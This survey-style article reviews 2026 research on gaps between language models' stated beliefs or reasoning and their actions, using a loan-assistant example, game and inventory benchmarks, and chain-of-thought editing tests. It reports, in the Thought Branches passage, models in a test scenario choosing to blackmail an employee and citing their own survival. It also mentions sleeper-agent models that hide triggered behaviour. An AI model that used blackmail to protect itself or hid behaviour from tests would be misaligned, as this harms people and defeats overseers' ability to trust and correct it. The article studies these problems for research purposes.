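The poker results suggest that the action step was rarely the problem. Perfect execution of stated conclusions would have changed fewer than 2 per cent of the decisions, while better estimates and better use of the rule could have changed many more. If the loan assistant writes "refuse" and then submits an approval, the bank needs to fix the link to its software, but if it writes down a 60 per cent risk and a 33 per cent limit and concludes "approve", the reasoning needs fixing. Mismatches were also easy to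 avoid in these tests, because the models wrote the action just after the conclusion in the same reply. A belief that a model states in one conversation may have much less influence on what it does in another.

### Good information, poorly used

A model might also fail earlier, by drawing the wrong belief from the evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looks for both kinds of failure in three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest game, two players each choose A or B at the same time, and a payoff table determines what each receives. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability. The model sees the payoffs and all earlier rounds, and answers with a single letter, without writing any reasoning.

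The researchers estimated the model's belief about the opponent by asking the model and by using a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations. Probes can find information that the model doesn't use, which is a problem for every study of this kind.

The first link, from observation to belief, was partly sound. In four of five tasks across three games, the probes recovered the hidden facts more accurately than the models reported them. But the probes were less accurate when a task needed more steps of inference. With the larger models, they identified which of two types of opponent the model faced more than 75 per cent of the time when this took one step, and less than 65 per cent when it took two. The models also reacted too weakly to new evidence as a game went on. By round 10, the correlation between their changes in belief and those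 Bayes' rule requires had fallen to less than half its initial value.

The second link, from belief to action, was weaker. Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned by always choosing the best reply to the belief that the probe decoded from its activations. This strategy beat the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games, though that figure includes even tiny improvements. On a scale from random play (0 per cent) to the best possible play (100 per cent), Llama's choices scored 34.4 per cent. Acting on its decoded belief would have closed 96.2 per cent of the remaining gap. Acting on the models' reported beliefs would also have earned more than their actual play.

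Part of the reason was the name of the move. Llama often gave the best reply a probability above 90 per cent when it was called A, but a much lower probability when it was called B. When the researchers switched the labels, the preference followed the letter A rather than the order of the options. The letter affected Llama's choices, but a sensible explanation would not mention it, just as it would not mention the position of the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment.

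Adding the belief the probe had found to the models' prompt changed their play considerably and reduced the bias towards A, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

*Instrumenting Failure*, by Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), adds a needed check to tests of this kind by measuring whether a model's moves respond to the situation at all. The study covers three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters in five games, with four opponents in each. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where a good player would vary its moves, the model always made the same move, so it could match its stated belief only by accident. Where the moves responded to the situation, they matched the best reply to the stated belief more often than chance for Qwen (by 19 percentage points) and Mistral (by 17), but less often for OLMo (by 4). However, the belief and the move came from separate prompts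 that described the opponent differently, so a model may have acted on a belief other than the one it reported.

### What a failure costs

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) measures what a knowing-doing gap costs a simulated business over months of work, which a wrong letter in a game doesn't show. A model manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions can hurt the business, including port congestion, a failing supplier and a change in demand, and the model has to infer them from noisy weekly reports. Shipping a unit by sea costs $4 and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. The model must write down its reasons for each order, so every decision comes with its diagnosis of the hidden conditions.

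For a fair comparison, Deb and Krishnan use a reference program that gets only the reports that the model gets. It updates the probability of each hidden condition by Bayes' rule, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action from a short list. A program with direct data on the congestion would beat any model, but its lead would reflect both better information and better decisions. The bottom of the scale is a simple ordering rule that tops the stock up to a fixed level and doesn't use any of the warning signs.

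skill = (cost of the simple rule − cost of the model) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of the reference)

In one scenario, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude saved $562 of a possible $2,169, which is a skill of 0.26. The table gives the results over 50 scenarios. "Named" is the share of hidden problems that the model mentioned in its reasons at least once after the problem began.

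| Model | Problems named | Average skill | Scenarios where it beat the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models detected problems about equally often, and on average within half a week, but their costs differed greatly. Grok and DeepSeek would have done better on average by ignoring the warning signs and following the simple rule.

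Even after a correct diagnosis, a model could do too little or too much. In the scenario above, Claude spotted the port congestion in week 16 and skipped that week's sea order. It placed some orders later, but by week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks. It then stopped ordering by sea altogether because it had 104 units on the way, but those units were stuck behind the congestion it had spotted. In another scenario, DeepSeek correctly diagnosed a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra stock and ordered 80 units, although it was selling about 20 a week and had 117 in transit. It finished with a skill of −1.45.

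Claude's mistake resembles Haiku's in the poker study. Claude's order matched its stated conclusion that it needed no more stock, but that conclusion didn't follow from its diagnosis.

The study also measured how often models ran out of stock in weeks when they had correctly named a current problem. The rate was 24 to 34 per cent, and 34 to 43 per cent in the scenarios with long disruptions. In weeks when a model had missed the problem, it was 11 to 19 per cent. Diagnosis presumably didn't cause the shortages, because problems are easiest to notice in the worst weeks and some shortages result from orders placed weeks earlier. The measure also leaves out excessive spending, so Grok could have the lowest rate of shortages after a correct diagnosis and still do worse than the simple rule.

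Deb and Krishnan conclude that these models fail mainly at acting rather than at perceiving. The fair reference makes this more convincing than earlier comparisons did, but it measures only the total money lost, not how much is due to each kind of failure. The reference program also has the exact probability that congestion will last another week, while the models got only a general description. A model that correctly names the congestion but expects it to clear tomorrow will order badly because of a wrong belief. The detection score also doesn't count false alarms, so a model that listed all six problems every week would get a perfect score. Some of the loss that looks like a failure to act probably comes from beliefs that were too vague or too broad to act on well.

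### Dividing regret in two

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, do divide the loss, using a formula. Expected regret is how much worse an action is than the best action in each possible state of the world, averaged over the states according to the agent's belief. It has two parts:

expected regret = R + I

R = value of the best single action under the belief − value of the action taken

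I = average value if the agent could learn the state before choosing − value of the best single action under the belief

R is the belief-action gap, which is zero if the agent takes the best action given its belief. I is the value of perfect state information, which is how much the agent would gain by learning the true state before acting.

Suppose the loan assistant can approve or refuse an applicant, who will either repay or default. Approval is worth 10 points if he repays and −20 if he defaults, and refusal is worth 0. The assistant believes the chance of default is 20 per cent, so approval is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average and is the better action. If the assistant knew the outcome in advance, it would approve only if he were going to repay, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average. I is therefore 8 − 4 = 4. R is 0 if the assistant approves and 4 if it refuses.

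| Believed chance of default | Action | R | I | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | approve | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 20% | refuse | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 30% | refuse | 1 | 6 | 7 |

In the last row, the assistant is less sure that the applicant will repay. Approval is now worth only 1 point, so the assistant loses little by refusing. Compared with the row above, R has fallen, I has risen and the total is slightly lower, although the assistant made the same choice. R can therefore improve just because the belief has become less certain.

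Neither part depends on whether the belief is true. If the assistant approved the loan and was certain that the applicant would repay, R and I would both be zero, even if the applicant was in fact certain to default. By contrast, the belief loss in Sun and colleagues' formula compares the reported probability with the true one.

### What changed after reasoning

Okcu and colleagues applied the formula to gpt-oss-20b as it moved around a small grid to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole map at every step. Over 3,194 decisions, they compared the move it made when it had to answer at once with the move it made after reasoning.

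| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted its estimated belief better, but the belief was less precise. The researchers estimated the belief with probes for the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Before reasoning, the position probe picked the exact cell 34.8 per cent of the time and came within one step 95.5 per cent of the time. After reasoning, these figures fell to 13.1 and 60.8 per cent.

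After reasoning, the model chose better moves even though the probes recovered its location less accurately. This doesn't necessarily mean it knew less about where it was, because each probe used activations from only one point in the text. The probes before reasoning used the end of the prompt, right after the map, and those after reasoning used the point just before the model wrote its move. The model's preferred move had typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, so by the end it may have needed the direction it had chosen more than the coordinates it had used to choose it.

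Other evidence suggests that the uncertainty came largely from the probes. The map was in the prompt, so a perfect reader would have been certain of the state, and the value of I would have been zero. In a comparison on 15 positions, the model was right every time when asked whether a neighbouring cell was blocked, while probes of its activations were right 73 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the direction.

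Blurrier probe readings could have lowered R, as in the last row of the loan example. Okcu and colleagues repeated the calculation on the 2,465 decisions where every probe identified the right state both before and after reasoning. R still fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, so wrong readings alone don't explain the result. But the probe readings were less certain after reasoning in these cases too, so blurring could still account for part of the fall.

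The values are another weakness. We chose the points in the loan example, but the researchers had to infer how much the agent valued each position by finding the values that made its observed moves look most sensible. On unseen positions, the inferred values predicted 29.2 per cent of the moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four possible moves. If the values describe the agent badly, a move that serves its real aims can look like a mistake and raise R. The fit was worse before reasoning, so R may have been too high then, and some of its fall may come from the better fit.

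The clearest evidence of a knowing-doing gap in this study comes from three cases in which the model walked into a wall although, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. This evidence doesn't depend on probes or inferred values. The researchers chose these cases from among the model's failures, so the cases show that the gap can occur, but not how often it does.

Okcu and colleagues also tracked the model's preferred move while it was reasoning. The preference changed 682 times, but only 14 of these changes coincided with any of its six answers about the current state switching between right and wrong. So the model rarely changed its preferred move because it had corrected a mistake about the map. It may still have used what it knew, since the questions concerned nearby walls, the key and the door, and a player who knows all of these may still have to work out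 the route. Edits to the written reasoning often changed the move, so the reasoning did affect the choice.

### What stronger models have changed

Newer models do much better when they need only one comparison to get from a belief to an action. Sobotka and colleagues repeated their game with GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without extended reasoning. In games with two actions, choosing the best reply to its own stated belief would have raised its payoff only 8.5 per cent of the time, so the gap between belief and action had almost closed. With three actions, the figure rose to 28.1 per cent. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, mostly stopped favouring a particular letter and reported more accurate beliefs. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that strong models had no regret on the simplest tables when they reasoned first.

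Longer tasks remain harder. Even the best model in STOCKTAKE missed more than a third of the possible saving. The models tested there date from the first half of 2026 or shortly after, and none of these studies shows how the models in use at the end of 2026 would perform.

In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 models know when they need tools, meaning help from other programs. Each model had a set of tools available, and had to say which ones a task required in one round and do the task in another. The table shows results for 398 tasks, such as translation, that the researchers judged to need no tools.

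| Model | Says that no tool is needed | Uses no tool | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 46% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 45% | 14% | 96% |

GPT-4o often requested tools that it then didn't use. The newer models did the opposite and used tools they hadn't requested, with a gap of about 35 percentage points for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Yet the two models that used unnecessary tools most often also completed the most tasks. A tool can be useful without being necessary, for instance to check a translation that the model could have written unaided. Some of these mismatches may therefore be sensible precautions.

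## Does the decision change when the stated reasoning is edited?

Suppose the bank makes the loan assistant fill in a checklist before it scores an applicant. The checklist has four items, each worth one mark: an income above 30,000, at least two years in the job, no missed payments, and debts below half of income. The assistant ticks the first three and writes a score of 3. The score matches the checklist, but this doesn't show that the assistant counted the ticks to get it.

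In a causal graph of this decision, one arrow runs from the application form to the checklist and another from the checklist to the score. A third may run directly from the form to the score. If the assistant bases the score only on its overall impression of the form, the checklist has no effect on the score. The two will still usually agree, because both come from the same form.

To find out whether the checklist affects the score, the bank has to change the checklist and leave the form alone. If the bank removes the tick for "no missed payments", a score that depends on the checklist should fall from 3 to 2. If the assistant still writes 3, the checklist didn't determine the score.

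### Editing a written structure

*Breaking the Chain* applies this test to 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. In all four tasks, a fixed rule turns something the model writes into an answer, so every edit implies exactly one new answer. The models grade students' chemistry answers by filling in a rubric and counting the items marked true. They judge factual claims by answering yes-or-no questions about the evidence, and claims about tables by writing a formal query. They also trace a short Python function line by line and give its output.

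Each model first writes its structure (the rubric, answers, query or trace) and its final answer. If the structure is wrong, the researchers replace it with the right one, which they call a correction. If it is right, they make a counterfactual edit, which introduces an error that should change the answer. They keep the original question in the prompt, put the edited structure at the start of the model's reply as though the model had written it, and let the model add only the final answer. They also turn off random sampling, so a new answer can't be due to chance.

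They report two main scores:

F_ID = share of cases where the first answer matches the model's own structure

F_Strong = share of cases where the first answer matches the model's own structure and the new answer matches the edited one

An assistant that writes 3 both before and after the edit counts towards F_ID but not F_Strong. The table shows the averages for all 12 models and the scores of the largest one, Qwen3-235B.

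| Task | F_ID, average | F_Strong, average | F_ID, largest model | F_Strong, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading (RiceChem) | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Fact-checking (AVeriTeC) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Claims about tables (TabFact) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Code traces (CRUXEval) | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

Excluding the largest model raises the fact-checking averages to 0.72 and 0.49, so about a third of the answers that matched the model's own checklist didn't match the edited one. The largest model did much worse on code, where its output matched its own trace 74 per cent of the time but followed the edited trace in only about a fifth of those cases.

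The low F_Strong for tables has a different cause. Models' answers often failed to match their own queries in the first place. The answers matched more often (48 per cent of the time) when the researchers supplied the query.

Models seem to rely more on a checklist, rubric or trace when they can't easily answer without it. They reached the right verdict on 82 per cent of the factual claims without a checklist, but gave the right chemistry grade only 27 per cent of the time without a rubric. The strongest models followed edited rubrics fairly reliably, with gaps between the two scores of roughly 6 to 13 percentage points. But they could often work out what a function returns by reading the code, and when they could, editing the trace had little influence on their answers.

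### Instructions, a tool and training

Under the standard prompt, models aren't told that the structure might be edited, so they could take an edit for a mistake. The researchers therefore also tried instructing models to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, even against common sense. On fact-checking, this raised F_Strong from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen3 32B but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 for Qwen3 8B. The largest model's F_Strong fell to 0.01. Its F_ID also dropped sharply, so it may have stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read. On code, the instruction barely changed the largest model's score.

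The researchers also had the model fill in the checklist and pass it to an external program, which applied the rule to calculate the answer. This cut the gap between F_ID and F_Strong to less than 0.03 in most combinations of model and task they tried, although two small models still had gaps of 0.18 and 0.26 on chemistry grading.

*Breaking the Chain* concludes that much of the gap came from difficulty applying the rule, but that for code, capable models had been bypassing the trace. The tool result alone can't distinguish between these explanations. With the tool, a model only has to copy the structure, so the test no longer shows what the model would do if it had to produce the answer itself.

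The tool is still a practical solution for the bank because it guarantees that the score follows from the checklist the assistant submits. But every mistake in the checklist now affects the score. Average accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.28 on tables, from 0.59 to 0.50 on fact-checking and from 0.40 to 0.30 on code, so models had often been reaching the right answer despite a faulty structure.

Finally, the researchers trained two models by preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to give the preferred one. The preferred answer followed the edited structure and the other stuck to the original answer. F_Strong for Qwen3 8B rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on chemistry grading and from 0.30 to 0.37 on code. On fact-checking, its F_ID rose from 0.72 to 0.93 and its accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92, while its F_Strong slipped from 0.31 to 0.29. An auditor who checked only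 whether verdicts matched checklists would have reported a great improvement, although the model followed edits no better than before. (A later section takes up training for consistency in general.)

### Editing ordinary reasoning

Most reasoning has no fixed rule that says what the answer should be after an edit. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, measures how much the answer changes instead. He had an agent built on GPT-4o answer questions step by step, reversed the logic of its first step, and let it continue from there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rated how similar the new answer was to the old one, from 0 to 1:

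faithfulness score = 1 − similarity

He counts a violation when a strong edit to the reasoning still leaves the final answer's similarity to the original above a threshold. The violation rate was 92 per cent for general knowledge, 96 per cent for science and 20 per cent for mathematics. In one case, he reversed a premise to deny that humans cause global warming, and the agent's final answer was still 97 per cent similar to the original.

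The contrast between mathematics and the other subjects is plausible, since a model can recall a well-known fact but usually has to calculate a sum. The exact rates are less trustworthy. The paper describes a set of 500 questions, but its overall violation rate of 77 per cent is based on only 30 pieces of reasoning. A rate of 96 per cent requires at least 23 cases and one of 92 per cent at least 12, which makes at least 35 in total, so the separate rates can't come from those 30.

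Similarity is also a poor measure of whether an answer has changed. Two paragraphs about a loan can be nearly identical even if one ends in approval and the other in refusal. In mathematics, the average similarity was 0.67. Even if the 20 per cent of answers counted as violations were identical to the originals, the rest would still have averaged about 0.59. That figure is hard to interpret, because two mathematical results are either equal or not. Wording may also differ between two runs without any edit, and Khanzadeh does not report how similar such runs are.

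The strength of an edit is just as hard to measure. Calling bacon a vegetable greatly changes a sentence's meaning, but it shouldn't change the answer to a question that doesn't depend on what bacon is. Le and colleagues had people rate how strongly edits should affect the answer. For edited reasoning, a standard measure of distance in meaning had almost no correlation with the human ratings (−0.06), while a language model's ratings correlated at 0.89. By the language model's ratings, more than half of the edits in existing test sets were too weak to justify a new answer, so keeping the original answer after such an edit isn't evidence against a model's reasoning.

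Le and colleagues measure two kinds of self-consistency. A model should change its answer after strong edits to its reasoning (responsive self-consistency) and keep it after trivial ones (robust self-consistency). On school science questions, strong edits to the reasoning changed 29 per cent of Llama 3 8B's answers, while strong edits to the question changed 84 per cent.

When a model needs its written steps, editing them can have a large effect on its answer. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B chains of two to six facts about made-up words, which it couldn't have memorised. When they replaced one intermediate result in its reasoning, 88 per cent of the time the model gave the exact answer that the replacement implied. Changing the model's activations at the same step had a smaller effect.

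### When ignoring the edit is right

A model that ignores a false statement in its reasoning may be right to do so, but all these tests count it against the model if its answer stays the same. One example in *Breaking the Chain* is a function that adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace correctly gives the intermediate value as 4. The researchers change this to 7, which implies an output of 14. The function still returns 8, so a model that answers 8 is correct. Its answer depends on the evidence, which here is the code, rather than on the trace.

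von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, treat the same behaviour as a strength. They planted wrong steps, invented facts and unrelated text in the correct reasoning of nine open models, and found that the models nearly always recovered. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt. After the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. Khanzadeh observed such recoveries as well but called them catastrophic for faithfulness. If a model writes down why it rejects a planted step, though, its answer may follow perfectly well from the reasoning as a whole.

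Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, partly allow for this. They inserted flawed arguments for a wrong answer into the reasoning of 12 open models. Their definition of faithfulness lets a model depart from earlier reasoning if it identifies the flaw. They judged 49.7 per cent of outputs unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning, explanation and answer didn't agree and the model gave no reason for the change. Such unexplained changes are a more serious fault than open disagreement with a planted error. But the definition also requires the inserted argument to change either the conclusion of the model's later reasoning or its answer, so a model that spots the flaw at once and returns to its original conclusion still fails.

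Whether the bank should want the assistant to follow an edit depends on who made it and why. Suppose an employee phones the applicant's previous lender, learns of a missed payment that isn't on the form, and updates the checklist. An assistant that relies only on the form will ignore her update. But if she ticked the wrong box by accident, ignoring the edit protects the applicant.

### What corrections add

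Corrections help tell these cases apart. Suppose the assistant ticks "no missed payments" although the form lists one, and the bank removes the tick. The checklist and the form now both support a score of 2. The table shows what should happen to the score, depending on what determines it.

| What determines the score | The bank adds an error to a correct checklist | The bank corrects a wrong checklist |
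|---|---|---|
| The checklist | changes | changes |
| A fresh, accurate reading of the form | stays the same | changes |
| The assistant's first impression | stays the same | stays the same |

A correction can distinguish an assistant that trusts the form from one that sticks to its first impression, which a counterfactual edit can't do. But this works only if the assistant reads the form accurately the second time. If it repeats its mistake, it will keep the same score even though it does rely on the form as it understands it.

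If the models in *Breaking the Chain* had ignored edits mainly because they relied on the evidence, they should have followed corrections more often than planted errors. For most combinations of model and task, they followed planted errors more often, and the gap was smallest in fact-checking. This counts against that explanation, but not decisively, because the researchers could only correct structures that a model had got wrong, and those probably came from harder cases. A fairer test would give the model both a correct and an incorrect checklist for the same form.

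The largest model kept ignoring edited traces even when the strong prompt told it to put them above everything else, so a lack of instructions can't be the whole reason. It may have been unable to set aside an answer it could read directly from the code.

### What following an edit shows

A model can also follow an edited rationale without having needed the original one. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compares removing a model's reasoning with replacing it with wrong reasoning. Removing it changed at most 20 per cent of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. On a task about spotting anachronisms, the models didn't need any reasoning to answer, yet wrong reasoning changed more than half of each model's answers. Similarly, the loan assistant might take its first score straight from the form but change it when the edited checklist contradicts it. It would then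 do well on F_Strong even though the original checklist had no effect on its first score.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested the original reasoning more directly. They deleted a sentence, let the model rewrite the rest, and repeated this until the idea stopped coming back. They used a scenario in which models sometimes decide to blackmail an employee who is having an affair. Some of the models wrote that their own survival took precedence over other ethical considerations. Removing such statements had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail, so this stated reason did little to cause the action. Removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

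In the same study, sentences that the researchers wrote to discourage blackmail had almost no effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. A handwritten edit can therefore make reasoning look less influential than it is. This can happen even when the model doesn't recognise the edit, and *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models have only a slight ability to detect such changes.

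A model's stated reasoning can also influence its answer without revealing what shaped that reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They took reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the hint, and copied it into a prompt without the hint. The more of it they copied, the more often the model chose the professor's answer.

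Most of these experiments use open models, because companies often prevent outsiders from editing the reasoning of closed commercial models. When Han and colleagues pasted reasoning into a conversation with closed models, the models often mistook it for something the user had said.

### Agents that ignore their own lessons

Some agents keep notes from earlier tasks, and researchers can edit these notes in the same way, even with commercial models. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (ICML 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues distinguish raw experience, the full records of past attempts, from condensed experience, the short lessons drawn from them. They call an agent faithful to its experience if changing the experience changes what the agent does. They tested this by emptying, shuffling or corrupting the notes, or replacing them with irrelevant ones.

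Agents relied heavily on the full records but little on the lessons. On simulated household chores, a team of agents running Qwen3-235B had a success rate of 78.4 per cent. Replacing the records with ones from unrelated tasks cut the rate to 47.8 per cent, while replacing the lessons with meaningless symbols left it almost unchanged at 77.6 per cent. GPT-5.2 showed the same contrast, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a different system.

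The full records might have made the lessons redundant, so the researchers also tested a system that stores only lessons. Removing the lessons made Gemini 2.5 Flash less successful at four kinds of web task, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or symbols did little harm. Some of the benefit seems to have come from having any block of text in that position.

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations for why models ignore the lessons: many lessons are too vague to guide a particular action, models pay more attention to the current task, and on some tasks models already know enough to succeed. The first and third make ignoring the lessons reasonable. If an agent would have checked a person's exact name anyway, corrupting the lesson that tells it to do so does little harm.

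But the study mostly measures success rates, which can stay the same while behaviour changes. If lessons help with ten tasks and hurt with ten others, removing them leaves the total unchanged. The researchers found cases in which an agent used its condensed experience and failed at a task, but succeeded without it. In one, an agent looking up a refund followed a stored tip not to open an order's details if the total was already visible, and got the task wrong. Without the lessons, it opened the details and found the right amount.

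## Does agreement between words and actions reveal the computation behind them?

Suppose the loan assistant passes every test so far. It names the entries that change its decisions, its probabilities fit its choices, and its score changes accordingly when the checklist is edited. The bank can predict the assistant's behavior fairly well, but nearly all the bank's evidence comes from comparing one piece of text with another.

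*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a model's written steps agreed with its answer but did not show how it had reached it. The model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation in several steps, in which a cosine came to 0.8 and the final result to 4. A reader would assume that the model had worked out the cosine first. But when researchers traced the computation inside the model, they found that it had started from the hinted 4 and worked backwards to the 0.8 that would lead there.

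Asking the question again without the hint could show that the hint affected the answer, but not that the model worked backwards from it. A model that did the calculation, got a different number and then switched to the hinted answer might write the same text.

### Comparing outputs with outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that existing tests of faithfulness measure self-consistency instead. The tests change the question or the written reasoning and check whether the new output is consistent with the old one, but they don't measure the process that produced the answer.

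On this view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model that has learned to imitate both answers and explanations may produce them through different computations. Inspecting those computations doesn't necessarily settle whether an explanation is faithful. A model could use the same parameters to produce two contradictory answers, and it is unclear how much the computations behind an answer and its explanation can differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

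Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 questions per task. For six of these tests, the table shows the percentage of explanations that passed on one task, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| What the tester does | What counts as a pass | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
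| Inserts a word that changes the answer | the explanation mentions the word | 65 | 52 | 58 |
| Suggests a wrong answer | the answer stays the same, or the explanation mentions the suggestion | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Cuts the reasoning short | the answer changes | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Replaces the reasoning with dots | the answer changes | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Adds a mistake to the reasoning | the answer changes | 58 | 18 | 0 |
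| Rewords the reasoning | the answer stays the same | 47 | 71 | 100 |

Llama 2 7B's measured faithfulness ranges from near zero to about two-thirds, depending on the test. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, barely reacted to the changes the tests made, so it got a perfect score when the test counted an unchanged answer as a pass and zero when the test required a changed answer.

This disagreement supports the argument without proving it. Some of it is noise, because the models wrote different explanations on each run and the scores changed with them. But the tests can't all be good measures of one property if they give such different results for the same model.

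### What the answer and the explanation draw on

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It measures a contribution by its Shapley value, which is the average change in the output when that part joins the others, taken over all the orders in which the parts could arrive. (Real prompts have too many orders to try, so the researchers use a random sample of combinations.)

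Take a form with only two entries. The assistant's chance of refusing the applicant depends on which of them it sees:

| Entries shown | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40% |
| Income only | 50% |
| Postcode only | 70% |
| Both | 90% |

Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 15. The postcode adds 30 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 35. Together they account for the whole rise from 40 to 90 per cent, with shares of 0.3 and 0.7.

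The researchers then calculate the same shares for each word of the explanation and average them. Say the assistant writes that the applicant's income is too low, and income has a share of 0.9 in producing that sentence, against 0.1 for the postcode. If a stands for the shares in the answer and e for those in the explanation, the score is:

CC-SHAP = Σ(a × e) / √( Σa² × Σe² ) = (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) / √(0.58 × 0.82) = 0.49

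A score of 1 means the answer and the explanation draw on the input in the same proportions, and −1 means the proportions are exactly reversed. On three of the tasks, the models' average scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.35. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral mostly scored higher than the versions without chat training, and model size made no clear difference. A full sentence may have to draw on parts of the question that a one-word answer doesn't need, so the low scores don't necessarily mean the explanations were false.

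CC-SHAP varies little from run to run, and it can show where the answer and the explanation differ. Parcalabescu and Frank concede that it still measures self-consistency, though they think it comes a step closer to measuring the model's workings. The score also doesn't depend on what the explanation means. If the postcode had a share of 0.7 in producing the sentence "your income is too low", the assistant would score a perfect 1 without mentioning the postcode.

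### When behaviour is enough

People can answer many questions about the bank's assistant without knowing how it computes its decisions. A regulator can find out whether postcode affects approvals by changing the postcode on an application and checking whether the decision changes. A refused applicant can find out the same way whether a higher income would help.

This reply works only for cases like those already tested. Parcalabescu and Frank mention "sleeper agents", models that hide unwanted behaviour until a trigger appears. Such a model can look consistent in every test that leaves out the trigger.

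Barez and colleagues classify the ways written reasoning goes wrong by how to detect each one and what the text is still useful for.

| Failure | How to detect it | What the text is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| The model rationalises an answer that a hint or bias gave it | Change the hint or the order of the options | Nothing, as an account of the decision: it describes a process that didn't decide the answer |
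| The model corrects a mistake without saying so | Read the steps and look for contradictions | The answer is right, but the written route to it may not be |
| The model uses a shortcut it doesn't mention | Inspect the model's internals | It is an incomplete account that can be useful after checking |

In one example of a silent correction, a model gives a triangle's longest side as 16 and then uses the right value, 13, a few lines later. As an example of the shortcut, Barez and colleagues cite research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of about that size. When asked for its method, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying. Nothing in that description looks wrong, and it leads to the right answer, so only the internal evidence reveals the shortcut.

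Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using reasoning text for communication and monitoring, but test it before relying on it as an explanation. Many researchers skip that test. Using GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, Barez and colleagues estimated that 21.7 per cent included a method or safety argument that depended on the text being faithful. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

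An explanation is faithful by their standard if it names the factors that mattered and correctly describes how they worked together. It doesn't have to list every internal operation.

### Removing shared concepts

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* tests faithfulness inside the model by comparing the concepts active when it answers directly with those active when it reasons first. It identifies these concepts with sparse autoencoders. A model's activations at a given layer are a long list of numbers, each of which usually helps to represent many things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts this list into a much longer one and rebuilds the original from it. Training keeps nearly all of the longer list's entries at zero, which encourages each entry to represent one recognisable thing. In one of the study's setups, the longer list had about 16,000 entries, of which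 roughly 105 were active at a time.

The researchers treat each entry as a concept. In the loan assistant, one might be active for low earnings and another for districts with many defaults. They recorded the active concepts at the point where the model gives its direct answer, then recorded them again at the same point after it had written out its reasoning. They used only questions on which the two answers agreed. Then they subtracted the concepts common to both from the activations behind the direct answer and measured the effect:

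drop = P(answer) − P(answer after removing the shared concepts)

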